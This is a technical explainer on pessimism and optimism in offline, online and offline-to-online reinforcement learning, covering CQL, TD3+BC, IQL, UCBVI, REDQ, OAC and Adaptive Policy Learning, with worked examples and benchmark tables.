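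*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points to the same weakness. Without approximation error, CQL's underestimate grows with the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, and is zero only if the two are identical. In experiments on mixtures of random and expert data, CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose. This fits the formula, since the expert's actions become rarer as that share grows.

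### Tying the policy to recorded actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the Q-values alone and restrained the policy. They started from TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, and changed one line. In TD3+BC, where BC stands for behaviour cloning, the policy π maximises the average of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

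over the recorded states s and actions a. The other change was to rescale the state features. The algorithm matched the best offline methods of its time on D4RL and took less than half their computing time. TD3+BC also divides Q by its average absolute size in each batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes, so that tasks with large rewards don't drown out the imitation term.

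In the example, let the action be a throttle position, with the common action at 0 and the rare one at 1, and let the estimated value rise linearly from 1 to 2. The best position is then 0.01 + λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the policy moves about a fifth of the way towards the rare action. The rare action's estimate is still 2, and *SelfBC* (2024) confirms that TD3's Bellman target is unchanged. The inflated estimate does little damage as long as the policy stays away from the rare action.

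Such a constraint limits overestimation but doesn't eliminate it. Kumar and colleagues found that BEAR, an earlier method of this kind, overestimated by only 4 on Hopper data from a single policy but by about 1,400 on data from a mixture of policies. The squared distance in TD3+BC also pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which can be a bad action when the data is mixed. For example, if half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive into it.

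### Leaving unseen actions out of the target

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which never evaluates an action outside the dataset. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes the method as three losses, which amount to the following steps.

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions. Squared errors count with weight τ where Q is above V, and with weight 1 − τ where it is below.
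2. Train Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′).
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, each with weight exp(β(Q − V)).

The fitted V is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 it is the average Q-value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the highest of those values. IQL replaces the maximum over all actions with a softened maximum over recorded ones. The second step uses ordinary squared error, which averages over the next states that followed an action, so that a lucky transition isn't mistaken for a good choice.

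In the example, V is 1.01 at τ = 0.5, 1.08 at τ = 0.9 and 1.5 at τ = 0.99. A value of τ close to 1 therefore brings overestimation back, but for actions that are rare in the log rather than absent from it. The weights in the third step have a similar effect. With β = 3, the lucky record counts 20 times as much as a common one, and the policy takes the rare action 17% of the time. It would take that action 1% of the time with β = 0, like the behaviour policy, and almost always with a very large β. According to the same 2025 paper, a loss like that of TD3+BC can replace this weighted imitation.

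| Method | Common action | Rare action | What the policy does | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | Takes the rare action | 2 |
| PEVI, Γ = 3/√n | 0.70 | 0 | Takes the common action | 0.70 |
| CQL, α = 0.05, with a maximum in the target | 1.02 | 0.35 | Takes the common action | 1.02 |
| TD3+BC, λ = 0.4 | 1 | 2 | Moves a fifth of the way to the rare action | 1.21 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9, β = 3 | 1 | 2 | Takes the rare action 17% of the time | 1.08 |

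The settings are only illustrative, so the table is no basis for ranking the methods. In the table, only PEVI passes back a value below 1, the common action's estimated value. The other three methods limit overestimation but don't guarantee a lower bound in every state.

### Competing with any covered policy

The guarantee for subtracting widths follows from three facts, provided that the widths are valid. The pessimistic estimate of a policy's value never exceeds its true value. The learned policy has the highest pessimistic estimate of all policies. And for any comparison policy π, the pessimistic estimate falls short of the true value by at most twice the widths along π's path. Together they give

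value of π − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the path of π)

Poorly recorded actions off that path don't affect the bound, however many there are. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property because the learner does about as well as if it had known in advance which data mattered. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The proof holds however the data collector chooses actions, even adaptively, as long as the rewards and next states come from the environment.

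Rashidinejad and colleagues turn the bound into a number of samples. They assume single-policy coverage, meaning that the best policy's concentrability coefficient C* is finite. With states, later visits count for less in C*, in line with the discount factor. Their algorithm, VI-LCB, also subtracts a width at every update. With S states and N samples, its expected suboptimality gap is at most of the order of

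√(S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N))

and the algorithm doesn't need to know C*. If the data come almost entirely from the best policy, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, as it does for behaviour cloning. The same analysis works with any other covered policy in place of the best one.

In this formula, the number of samples needed grows faster with the horizon than with poorer coverage. For example, with 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.9, total rewards can reach 10, and the formula gives 20 million samples for a gap of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound for any algorithm is only about 100,000, and most of the difference comes from the power of 1 − γ. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) removed one factor of the horizon from the upper bound, and Steier reports that later work settled the question for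 problems with small numbers of states.

PEVI's guarantee is stronger than what imitation can offer, because the best policy covered by the data may be one that nobody followed from start to finish. In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, for example, the learner has to join pieces of different recorded routes. On one medium-sized maze, behaviour cloning never reached the goal, while CQL reached it in about 61% of attempts. On a large maze, CQL's success rate fell to about 16%. CQL's theoretical guarantee is weaker than PEVI's. It is that the learned policy will not be much worse than the behaviour policy, with an error term that shrinks as data accumulate.

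All of this assumes that the log comes from a single environment. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a log that mixes several environments without recording which data came from which environment. PEVI then converges to the best policy for the average environment, which may not be the best for any of the real ones.

### What the caution costs

If the rare action in the example were actually worth 2, PEVI would lose 1 every time it reached that state, and further training on the same log wouldn't help. A pessimistic learner can recombine recorded behaviour, but it can't find good behaviour that the log lacks. Steier formally states that when the concentrability coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions. For poorly covered problems, the survey recommends estimating how good a candidate policy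 might be and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

The penalty can also remain after the conditions that justified it have changed. PEVI's width would shrink if new records came in, but the extra terms in CQL and TD3+BC are part of the loss and stay in effect until someone reduces or removes them. This becomes a practical problem when CQL continues training online and its performance drops.

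Offline methods also require someone to choose α, λ or τ without testing candidate values in the environment. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's changes to network design and training procedure and kept only its penalty, performance fell sharply on many D4RL tasks. They suspect that CQL's developers selected those changes on the same benchmark, so the published scores may overstate how well CQL would work on a new problem.

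They also found that every offline algorithm they examined, including their own, produced erratic policies. A policy with a good average could do very badly in single episodes, and results varied between evaluations near the end of training. Policies that TD3 learned online were much steadier. Instability is a bigger problem offline because the learner gets only one attempt, whereas an online learner can keep an earlier version of its policy if the latest one performs poorly.

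### Good policies from wrong rewards

High benchmark scores don't always show that pessimism makes value estimates accurate enough to act on, because a pessimistic algorithm can score well even when trained on the wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. For many of these agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards' negatives. On Hopper, where the robot has to move forward quickly without falling, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC often still learned much better behaviour than the data contained. In a few cases it did better than with the true rewards.

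Accurate values can't explain this, since the rewards were unrelated to the task or contradicted it. According to Li and colleagues, a sufficiently pessimistic learner treats leaving the data as worse than anything in the data, so it looks for policies that can stay inside for a long time, whatever the rewards are. They also note that episodes in the Hopper data end when the robot falls, so long episodes are mostly good ones, and a policy that stays within the data has to keep the robot upright. For the wrong-reward runs, they removed the final transitions of episodes that ended in a fall, so that falling led out of the data instead of to a known end.

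They proved that both parts together are sufficient for a nearly optimal policy, and illustrated this with PEVI in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and recording stopped when it touched the lava. PEVI solved the task with all three kinds of wrong reward. Behaviour cloning failed because it copies actions that are common in the data, even when they lead to a place where the data end.

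The effect disappeared where the explanation predicts it should. Every episode in the HalfCheetah data lasts 1,000 steps, so survival does not distinguish good behavior from bad. Algorithms trained on that data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The medium-replay data for Hopper and for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, come from many different policies and include many ways of surviving, both good and bad. On those datasets, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than true ones. With broader coverage, a pessimistic learner can find a better policy, but it also depends more on correct rewards.

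The bias can also work against the user. If a hospital's records stop when a patient recovers and don't mark recovery as an outcome, a pessimistic learner would favour treatments that keep patients in the records. Li and colleagues warn that with such data, even the correct reward may not produce the intended behaviour.

A recommended control is to train each algorithm on wrong rewards as well, which helps show how much of its performance comes from the rewards and how much from staying close to the data. The original CQL results lack this control. On the medium datasets, CQL scored 58 on Hopper and 44 on HalfCheetah, while behaviour cloning scored 29 and 36. Some of CQL's larger gain on Hopper may come from avoiding falls, which end episodes in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah, rather than from better value estimates.

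## Greedy and optimistic updates on fresh data

In a bandit, UCB only has to add a bonus to the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. When actions change the state, an unfamiliar state may be many steps away, and the agent can only reach it by taking familiar actions first. An optimistic agent therefore includes the bonus in the Bellman target, so that the bonus for an unexplored state also raises the estimated values of the actions that lead there.

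### Spreading a bonus to earlier states

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm of this kind called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). It is still a textbook case, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it with an outline of the proof. Episodes last H steps, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, computing

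Q̂(s, a) = reward + estimated value of the next state + b(s, a)

The bonus b is proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. An untried action gets the highest possible value, H. No estimate may exceed H or rise from one episode to the next. The agent takes the action with the highest Q̂ at every step. This is close to PEVI, except that it adds the width instead of subtracting it, and the agent collects new data and recalculates its estimates after every episode.

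Suppose that in the earlier corridor with 20 choices between two actions, a wrong choice ends the episode and the only reward is 1 at the far end. Suppose also that the agent knows each action always has the same result, so one try is enough. Every untried action then has an optimistic value of 1, and so does every action that leads towards an untried one. Each failed episode permanently rules out one of the 20 wrong actions, so the agent reaches the end by the 21st episode at the latest, compared with about a million episodes for random choices.

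### Why optimistic mistakes don't last

Azar and colleagues' proof that regret stays small has four main steps.

1. With high probability, the optimistic estimates are never below the true values of the best policy.
2. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the agent overestimates the policy it is following.
3. That overestimate is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses along the agent's own path, plus smaller terms.
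4. Every step the agent takes raises a count and shrinks a bonus. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … over N visits is at most 2√N. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the bonuses add up to at most the order of H√(SAT), ignoring logarithms.

An overestimated action lowers reward only while its bonus is large enough to make it look best, and the bonus shrinks each time the agent takes that action. Total regret grows like √T, so the average loss per step halves each time the agent's experience quadruples.

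The guarantee for PEVI also sums widths, but along the path of the policy it competes with, so they are small only if the logged data covers that path. The guarantee for an optimistic agent sums the widths along the agent's own path, which shrink as it acts and collects data. The agent therefore needs no coverage at the start, but it must be able to interact with the environment.

A second version of UCBVI improves the bound by a factor of √H. The simple bonus assumes only that the value of the next state lies between 0 and H, whereas the better one uses the variance the agent has observed. Over an episode, these variances add up to no more than the variance of the total reward. For long enough training, regret is then of order √(HSAT), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. Long, Li and Wu (2026) report in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth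 Kernels* that a later algorithm, MVP, reaches the best possible rate for any number of episodes. No algorithm that learns Q-values directly, without estimating the transitions, has matched it.

These rates omit constants that matter a lot in practice. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, tightened the simple bonus from 7HL/√n to 2HL/√n, where L is a logarithm. For a problem with five states, two actions and 10,000 episodes of ten steps, L is about 20. The agent must then take the same action in the same state 1,600 times before even the tighter bonus falls to 10, the highest possible total reward. With the original factor of 7, it must do so almost 20,000 times. In RiverSwim, a small test problem in which a swimmer has to keep swimming against a current, Drago and colleagues found that a similar tightening of the variance-based bonus cut regret roughly in half.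 MVP has the better theoretical rate, but its regret did not level off during the test.

### Bonuses without visit counts

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses problems with too many states to count visits to each one. It makes the same linearity assumption as PEVI, with d known features. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds the same width β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) that PEVI subtracts. The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as an effective visit count, to which visits to similar states and actions also contribute. Regret is of order √(d³H³T) and does not depend on the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduced this bound by a factor of √(dH), making it optimal up to logarithmic factors.

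The guarantee is still far from practical. With 20 features and ten steps, the LSVI-UCB formula gives on the order of 80 million samples to find a policy within 1 of the optimum. If the environment is only approximately linear, with an error of ζ, the regret bound grows by ζdHT. In the same example, an error above half a percent pushes the bound above the maximum possible regret, ignoring constants.

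Theorists have recently extended strict optimism to actor-critic methods. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that its critic, the learned Q-function, is optimistic for all states and actions at once. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) adds a bonus to the reward while learning the features. Both results rely on structural assumptions that nobody can check for an ordinary neural network.

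Random network distillation is a practical substitute for visit counts. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict its output on the states that the agent visits. The prediction error is low for familiar states and high for unfamiliar ones, so the agent adds it to the reward as a novelty bonus. The Bellman target then carries this bonus back to earlier states, as in UCBVI. But the error is not a confidence width, so nothing ensures that the value estimates stay above the true values. The user also has to choose the weight of the bonus, which can bias the final policy towards novelty.

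### Greedy learning with random noise

The most common deep methods for continuous actions don't use such bonuses. TD3 trains its policy to maximise the current Q-estimate and adds a little Gaussian noise to each action while collecting data. It acts entirely at random for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns a stochastic policy and rewards randomness by adding −α log π(a|s) to its objective. This term keeps the agent trying different actions, but it doesn't depend on how much the agent has already learned about each action.

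Whether noise is enough depends mainly on how soon the rewards reflect progress. Suppose every correct choice in the corridor earns a small reward. A greedy learner that starts with all estimates at zero and breaks ties at random fails about once per room and completes the corridor in the 21st episode on average, so it hardly needs optimism. If the only reward is at the end, its estimates all stay at zero and it chooses at random until it first succeeds. Azar and colleagues warn that undirected exploration can take exponentially long in such problems.

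Simulated running robots are closer to the first case, because they earn reward at every step for moving forward, and a slightly better stride immediately earns slightly more. We therefore can't infer from greedy methods' good benchmark results on these robots how they would do in a maze with a reward only at the goal. Greedy methods can also fail when rewards are frequent, as with the greedy newcomer in the commute example, who got a reward every morning but never took the tram.

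### The pessimism in online targets

Standard online methods also contain some pessimism. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that TD3's predecessor clearly overestimated its values even while it collected fresh data. New experience corrects such errors, but the policy keeps learning from them in the meantime. TD3 therefore trains two Q-networks towards the same target,

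r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

where a′ is the policy's action at the next state plus a little noise.

The minimum of two numbers is their mean minus half their difference, and half their difference is their standard deviation. If the estimates are 10 and 14, the mean is 12, the standard deviation is 2 and the minimum is 10. TD3's target is thus a lower confidence bound whose width depends on the difference between two networks' estimates. Removing the minimum gave the following average scores after a million steps.

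| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum makes a very large difference on Ant, a four-legged robot, but none on HalfCheetah. It is also only mildly pessimistic and works only with fresh data, since it did not prevent runaway estimates on logged Hopper data.

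Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, made the degree of pessimism adjustable. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains N = 10 Q-networks and makes 20 updates for every step in the environment. For each update it draws M = 2 of the networks at random and computes the target

r + γ · (min over the M networks of Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′))

The last term is SAC's reward for randomness. The policy maximises the average estimate of all ten networks, so REDQ chooses actions roughly greedily even though its target is pessimistic. Later methods also use REDQ as a learner that starts from offline data.

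Chen, Wang and colleagues proved that, if the networks' errors are independent and average out to zero, the bias of the target depends on M and not on N. More networks make the average estimate steadier, and a larger M makes the target lower. For ten equally good actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum over actions has these average errors before discounting:

| Networks in the minimum (M) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
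|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

In the experiments on Ant, M = 2 performed best overall but already produced a slight underestimate, probably because a policy over continuous actions exploits errors less thoroughly than an exact maximum does. With larger M, the negative bias built up through the Bellman targets and made learning difficult. Taking the minimum over a whole ensemble of more than three networks failed for the same reason.

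How much the bias varies across states and actions matters as well as its average. If every action is underestimated by the same amount, the agent still chooses correctly. REDQ's bias was small and nearly the same across the states and actions its policy visited, while SAC with the same 20 updates per step had a very uneven bias and performed poorly on the harder robots.

### Exploring with an upper bound

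Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy avoids underestimated actions, so the errors don't spread through the targets. But if the agent avoids an action, it never finds out that the estimate was too low. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this pessimistic underexploration. If the lower bound has a false peak, the policy concentrates around it and stops sampling the actions that would expose the error. Exploring with symmetric noise is also wasteful, since about half of the noise points back towards actions that earlier policies have already tried.

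Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the lower bound for training both the Q-networks and the main policy. To collect data, it computes an upper bound from the same two networks,

mean(Q₁, Q₂) + β · ½|Q₁ − Q₂|

and shifts the main policy's average action in the direction in which this bound rises. A limit on the shift keeps the data close to what the main policy would produce. The upper bound never enters a Bellman target, so it can affect the estimates only through the data it helps to collect. This makes OAC less thoroughly optimistic than UCBVI, because a bonus for a distant state can't spread backwards.

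On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated robots, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). OAC did somewhat better on Ant and no better on Walker2d, and the HalfCheetah results varied too much to compare. As a control, Ciosek and colleagues shifted the exploration policy towards the lower bound instead. This did worse on Humanoid but made little or no difference on the other robots. The evidence that optimism itself helped therefore comes mainly from Humanoid, where rewards are not sparse.

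*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the limit on the shift and instead corrects the policy's training for the mismatch in the data. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimistic exploration to tasks with safety costs. Its exploration policy uses an upper bound for rewards and a lower bound for costs, so it is optimistic about both.

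Tactical Optimism and Pessimism, an algorithm from 2021, adjusts its degree of optimism during training because the best degree differs between tasks and can change as the agent learns. It values an action at the mean estimate plus β times the disagreement between its networks, and β may be negative. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses β from a small set, and its reward is the change in the agent's return. Unlike OAC, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism uses the chosen β for learning values as well as for acting. The bandit problem is harder than in the earlier examples because the agent keeps changing, so the β that was best earlier may no longer be the best.

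### How much pessimism online learning needs

Recent studies agree that online critics need some protection against overestimation but disagree on what kind. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces the problem to randomness in the Bellman targets and derives a penalty based on their variance. It concludes that this simple shift is enough, assuming extreme errors are rare. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too large a penalty can make a better but unfamiliar action look worse than a familiar one. They draw the size of the penalty at random each time and give uncertain samples less weight in training.

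*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, questions whether the pessimism is about uncertainty at all. It argues that overestimates of untried actions are harmless or even useful for online exploration, and that the damage comes from the neural networks, whose parameters grow out of control until the networks can hardly learn anything new. According to the tutorial, normalising the networks' internal features or periodically resetting the networks may be able to replace pessimistic targets. An online agent could then keep its value estimates stable without being discouraged from trying unfamiliar actions.

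## One update rule for each data source

The obvious options for an agent that has trained on a log and can now interact with its environment are to keep its offline algorithm, including the penalty, or to switch to an online one. Zheng and colleagues first tried both on the medium-replay data for Hopper. They trained CQL, an offline algorithm, and REDQ, an online one, on the log for 100,000 updates. Each agent then alternated between 1,000 steps in the environment and 10,000 updates until it had taken about 100,000 steps.

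Both agents started the online phase with normalised scores below 30, so they had plenty of room to improve. CQL remained stable but gained little, ending at 37. REDQ was very unstable and ended at 0, the level of a random policy. The logged data hurt REDQ, which reached 78 on the same robot when it started from scratch without that data.

### A penalty that depends on the buffer

Adaptive Policy Learning (APL) combines the two algorithms in one loss:

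online loss + W · offline penalty

The weight W is 0 for samples from a small buffer of recent experience and 1 for all other samples. Zheng and colleagues built two versions. GCQL (Greedy-Conservative Q-ensemble Learning) uses REDQ's squared Bellman error as the online loss and CQL's extra term as the penalty. It trains five Q-networks instead of REDQ's usual ten. GCTD3BC applies the rule to the policy instead of the Q-values. Its policy maximises

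λ · Q(s, π(s)) − W · (π(s) − a)²

which is the TD3+BC objective for W = 1 and the TD3 objective for W = 0. Setting W to 0 still leaves the mild pessimism in REDQ's and TD3's targets.

The small "online" buffer holds the latest 20,000 transitions. The large "offline" buffer has room for 3 million and contains both the log and everything the agent has collected. Before each update, the algorithm draws a whole batch from the online buffer with probability p and from the offline buffer otherwise. GCQL uses p = 0.5 and GCTD3BC uses p = 0.1. During the first 10,000 steps of interaction, both versions draw only from the offline buffer, so every update includes the penalty.

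Fresh transitions go into both buffers, so the penalty still applies when the algorithm draws one from the large buffer. With a log of a million transitions, this happens in about one in 56 draws of a recent transition for GCQL and one in seven for GCTD3BC. After another 20,000 steps, the transition is only in the large buffer, and the penalty always applies. By the end of training, this is true of 80,000 of the 100,000 transitions the agent collected. The rule therefore depends on how recent a transition is at least as much as on where it came from.

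Recency fits Zheng and colleagues' justification that recent data come from policies close to the current one. But the older data in the small buffer may not come from very close policies. With 10,000 updates for every 1,000 steps, the policy has gone through almost 200,000 updates since it collected the oldest transition there.

### Results on twelve datasets

Zheng and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with four logs per robot. Every method that used a log had about 100,000 steps of interaction. The strongest competitor, OFF2ON, combines a pessimistic ensemble of Q-networks with a replay scheme that favours logged samples resembling the current policy's behaviour. The table shows the sum of the three robots' normalised scores for each kind of log.

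| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCQL | 190 | 243 | 231 | 305 | 969 |
| GCTD3BC | 109 | 251 | 230 | 315 | 905 |
| OFF2ON | 186 | 206 | 188 | 283 | 863 |
| TD3+BC | 52 | 202 | 145 | 318 | 717 |
| CQL | 63 | 178 | 144 | 306 | 691 |
| IQL | 45 | 133 | 103 | 168 | 449 |
| REDQ after pre-training | 39 | 51 | 41 | 61 | 192 |
| REDQ from scratch | 208 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 832 |

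REDQ trained from scratch uses no logged data, so its score for each of the three robots is the same in every column. Zheng and colleagues report a total of 624, but that counts each robot's score three times instead of four. The correct total is 832, which makes REDQ a much stronger baseline and puts it ahead of every method that uses an unchanged offline algorithm.

APL's advantage is largest on the medium and medium-replay logs, where the recorded behaviour is useful but can be improved. On medium-expert data, TD3+BC with its penalty always on does best by a small margin. That log already contains expert behaviour, so a greedy update can improve on it only slightly.

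Results with the random logs were mixed. On HalfCheetah, GCQL scored 101 and REDQ trained from scratch scored 59. But REDQ did better on Walker2d, by 71 to 31, and on Hopper, by 78 to 58. With five seeds (runs with different random starting conditions), the Walker2d difference is about three standard errors and the Hopper difference is less than one. On Walker2d, the agent would probably have done better without the log, though part of the difference may be due to computation, because REDQ's original code uses twice as many networks as GCQL and twice as many updates per step.

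Five seeds are enough to take GCQL's overall lead seriously. Its lead of 106 points over OFF2ON has a standard error of about 34, if runs on different datasets are independent. That error reflects only random variation between training runs, so the comparison could still be unfair. The OFF2ON runs started from agents that its developers had pre-trained. Zheng and colleagues copied the scores for another competitor, AWAC, from its original paper, which covers only nine of the twelve datasets.

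The IQL total is a poor measure of what the algorithm can do. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 810 for IQL on newer versions of the same twelve datasets, with ten times as much pre-training and interaction. In the same tests, APL reached 972 with a tenth of IQL's interaction, which is better evidence for APL than the original comparison with IQL.

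### Separating the penalty from the buffers

APL differs from plain CQL in both its penalty rule and its sampling, since half of GCQL's batches come from a small buffer of the latest 20,000 transitions. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues tested a version of GCQL with W fixed at 1 and another that also lacked the small buffer. All versions did well when the log contained expert data. On the other three logs, fixing W at 1 clearly reduced performance, and removing the small buffer reduced it further. On the medium data, the version without the small buffer was also unstable, as plain CQL was.

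This ablation covers only HalfCheetah, with three seeds, and a greedy update is least risky on that robot. Its episodes never end early, and TD3 did no worse there without the pessimistic minimum over its two critics. The ablation is therefore good evidence that an always-on penalty limits performance on HalfCheetah, but weak evidence that dropping the penalty is safe elsewhere.

In tests on Walker2d, values of p above 0.5 worked better with medium and medium-replay data, and values below 0.5 worked better with random and medium-expert data. Only 0.5 gave a clear improvement on both medium and random data. But p controls both how much recent data the agent trains on and how often the penalty applies, so here too we can't tell from the tests which of the two mattered. The amount of pre-training and the number of updates per round had little effect, except with random data.

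Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) later made a more useful comparison in *A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the competing methods the same pair of buffers, so the methods differed mainly in when the penalty applied. The table shows total scores after 100,000 steps of interaction, averaged over five seeds. The robot totals cover nine datasets and exclude medium-expert data, and the maze totals cover the six AntMaze tasks.

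| Penalty | TD3+BC, robots | CQL, robots | CQL, mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before interaction | 390 | 467 | 320 |
| Always on | 455 | 501 | 360 |
| Always off | 533 | 556 | not reported |
| Off for recent data (APL) | 647 | 618 | 156 |

On the robots, APL's rule beat both fixed choices. With TD3+BC, it raised the total from 455 to 647, even though its setting of p = 0.1 keeps the penalty on at least 90% of samples. A uniform 10% cut in the penalty seems unlikely to produce that gain, so it probably matters that the penalty disappears mainly in the states the agent now visits. Testing a weaker penalty on all samples would settle the question, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues did this.

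The rule can fail badly in mazes. With CQL as the base, APL never reached the goal in either large maze, while CQL with its usual penalty reached it in 42% and 35% of attempts. Guo and colleagues left out the maze results with the penalty always off because those results were so poor. They explain that the agent needs offline objectives to keep it close to the recorded routes because it is rewarded only at the goal. The results also depend on the base algorithm. With SPOT, another offline method that restrains the policy, APL scored 363 in the mazes and the always-on penalty scored 345, both below the 368 scored before interaction.

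Even on the robots, the rule made training less predictable. On HalfCheetah's medium data, APL with CQL had an average score of 45 with a standard deviation of 39, so some runs must have gone very badly. With the penalty always on, the average score was 49 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

### The case for trusting recent data

A Bellman target is least reliable when it depends on an out-of-distribution action at the next state. In recent data, the agent usually took an action at that state similar to the one it would choose now, so the buffer also records what followed. In an old log, the behaviour policy may have chosen a quite different action there.

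The paired-agent experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues support this argument. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, much of the performance gap disappeared, and at 50% it disappeared completely. Neither agent used a penalty, so when half of a batch is fresh data, a penalty on the other half may be unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for ordinary logs, because the passive agent's other data came from an identical algorithm learning the same game at the same time.

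Old data help by adding variety. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the small buffer holds only 20 of them, all from similar policies. Such narrow data can be harmful even when they initially match the learner's policy. The copied agent, for example, got worse when trained on data from its frozen original. Its performance fell more slowly when Ostrovski and colleagues trained it on the original's replay buffer, which contained data from many earlier policies.

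This result also shows that closeness to the current policy isn't enough to make data trustworthy. The frozen agent's data were as close as possible to the copy's own policy when training began, but they didn't adapt as the copy changed. The small buffer is trustworthy mainly because new experience keeps coming in and tests the latest policy's mistakes. If interaction stopped, the same 20,000 transitions would be an ordinary and rather narrow log, but W would still be 0.

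### The case against judging a record by its origin

The commute example shows that a record's origin can be a bad guide to the error in its target. Suppose the newcomer walks to the station tomorrow and takes the train. The walk is a fresh transition, but its target is still too high because the maximum comes from the lucky bike ride in the diary. A logged bus trip ends at work, so its target is just the recorded time, with no estimate of a later action. A rule based on origin drops the penalty for the walk and keeps it for the bus trip, although only the walk's target is wrong.

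In practice the damage may be smaller, because both kinds of update change the same Q-function. The penalised updates on the diary's station records lower the estimate for the bike, and the fresh walk's target uses that lower estimate. But penalised updates can also hold down the estimate for an action that the agent has just found to be good.

The earlier CQL example shows the effect for a single state. A common action has an estimated value of 1 and a rare action has an estimated value of 2. This time, suppose both estimates are correct, so the agent should switch to the rare action. With α = 0.05, p = 0.5 and one table entry per action, the common action's Q-value stays close to 1 and the rare action's settles as follows.

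| Where the state occurs and how often the rare action appears | Penalty on all samples | Penalty on large buffer only |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in both buffers, 1% of records in each | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Equally in both buffers, 1% in the large one and 90% in the small one | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Only in the small buffer, 1% of records | 0.35 | 2.00 |

In the first row, APL's rule has exactly the same effect as halving α for all samples. The two treatments act on the same number and average out, and the agent still prefers the common action. In the second row, the agent already takes the rare action most of the time, so CQL's penalty has almost disappeared without any special rule. The rule makes a decisive difference only in the third row, where the agent has just tried a promising action in a state that the log doesn't contain. (This ignores the few draws of that state from the large buffer.)

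With a neural network, these three cases aren't fully separate, because an update in one state also changes the values in similar states. Experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Their passive agent performed as well as its active twin when it used the lower layers of the twin's network and trained only the output layer. The more layers it trained passively, the worse it did. In GCQL, batches from both buffers update every layer, so W can't confine either the greedy update or the penalty to one source.

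Bandit theory gives a simpler version of the objection. Sentenac and colleagues pool logged and new rewards, so an option's confidence width depends only on how many records it has. An option with a thousand logged records therefore needs less caution than one the agent tried twice yesterday, whereas APL's rule would apply more caution to the logged option.

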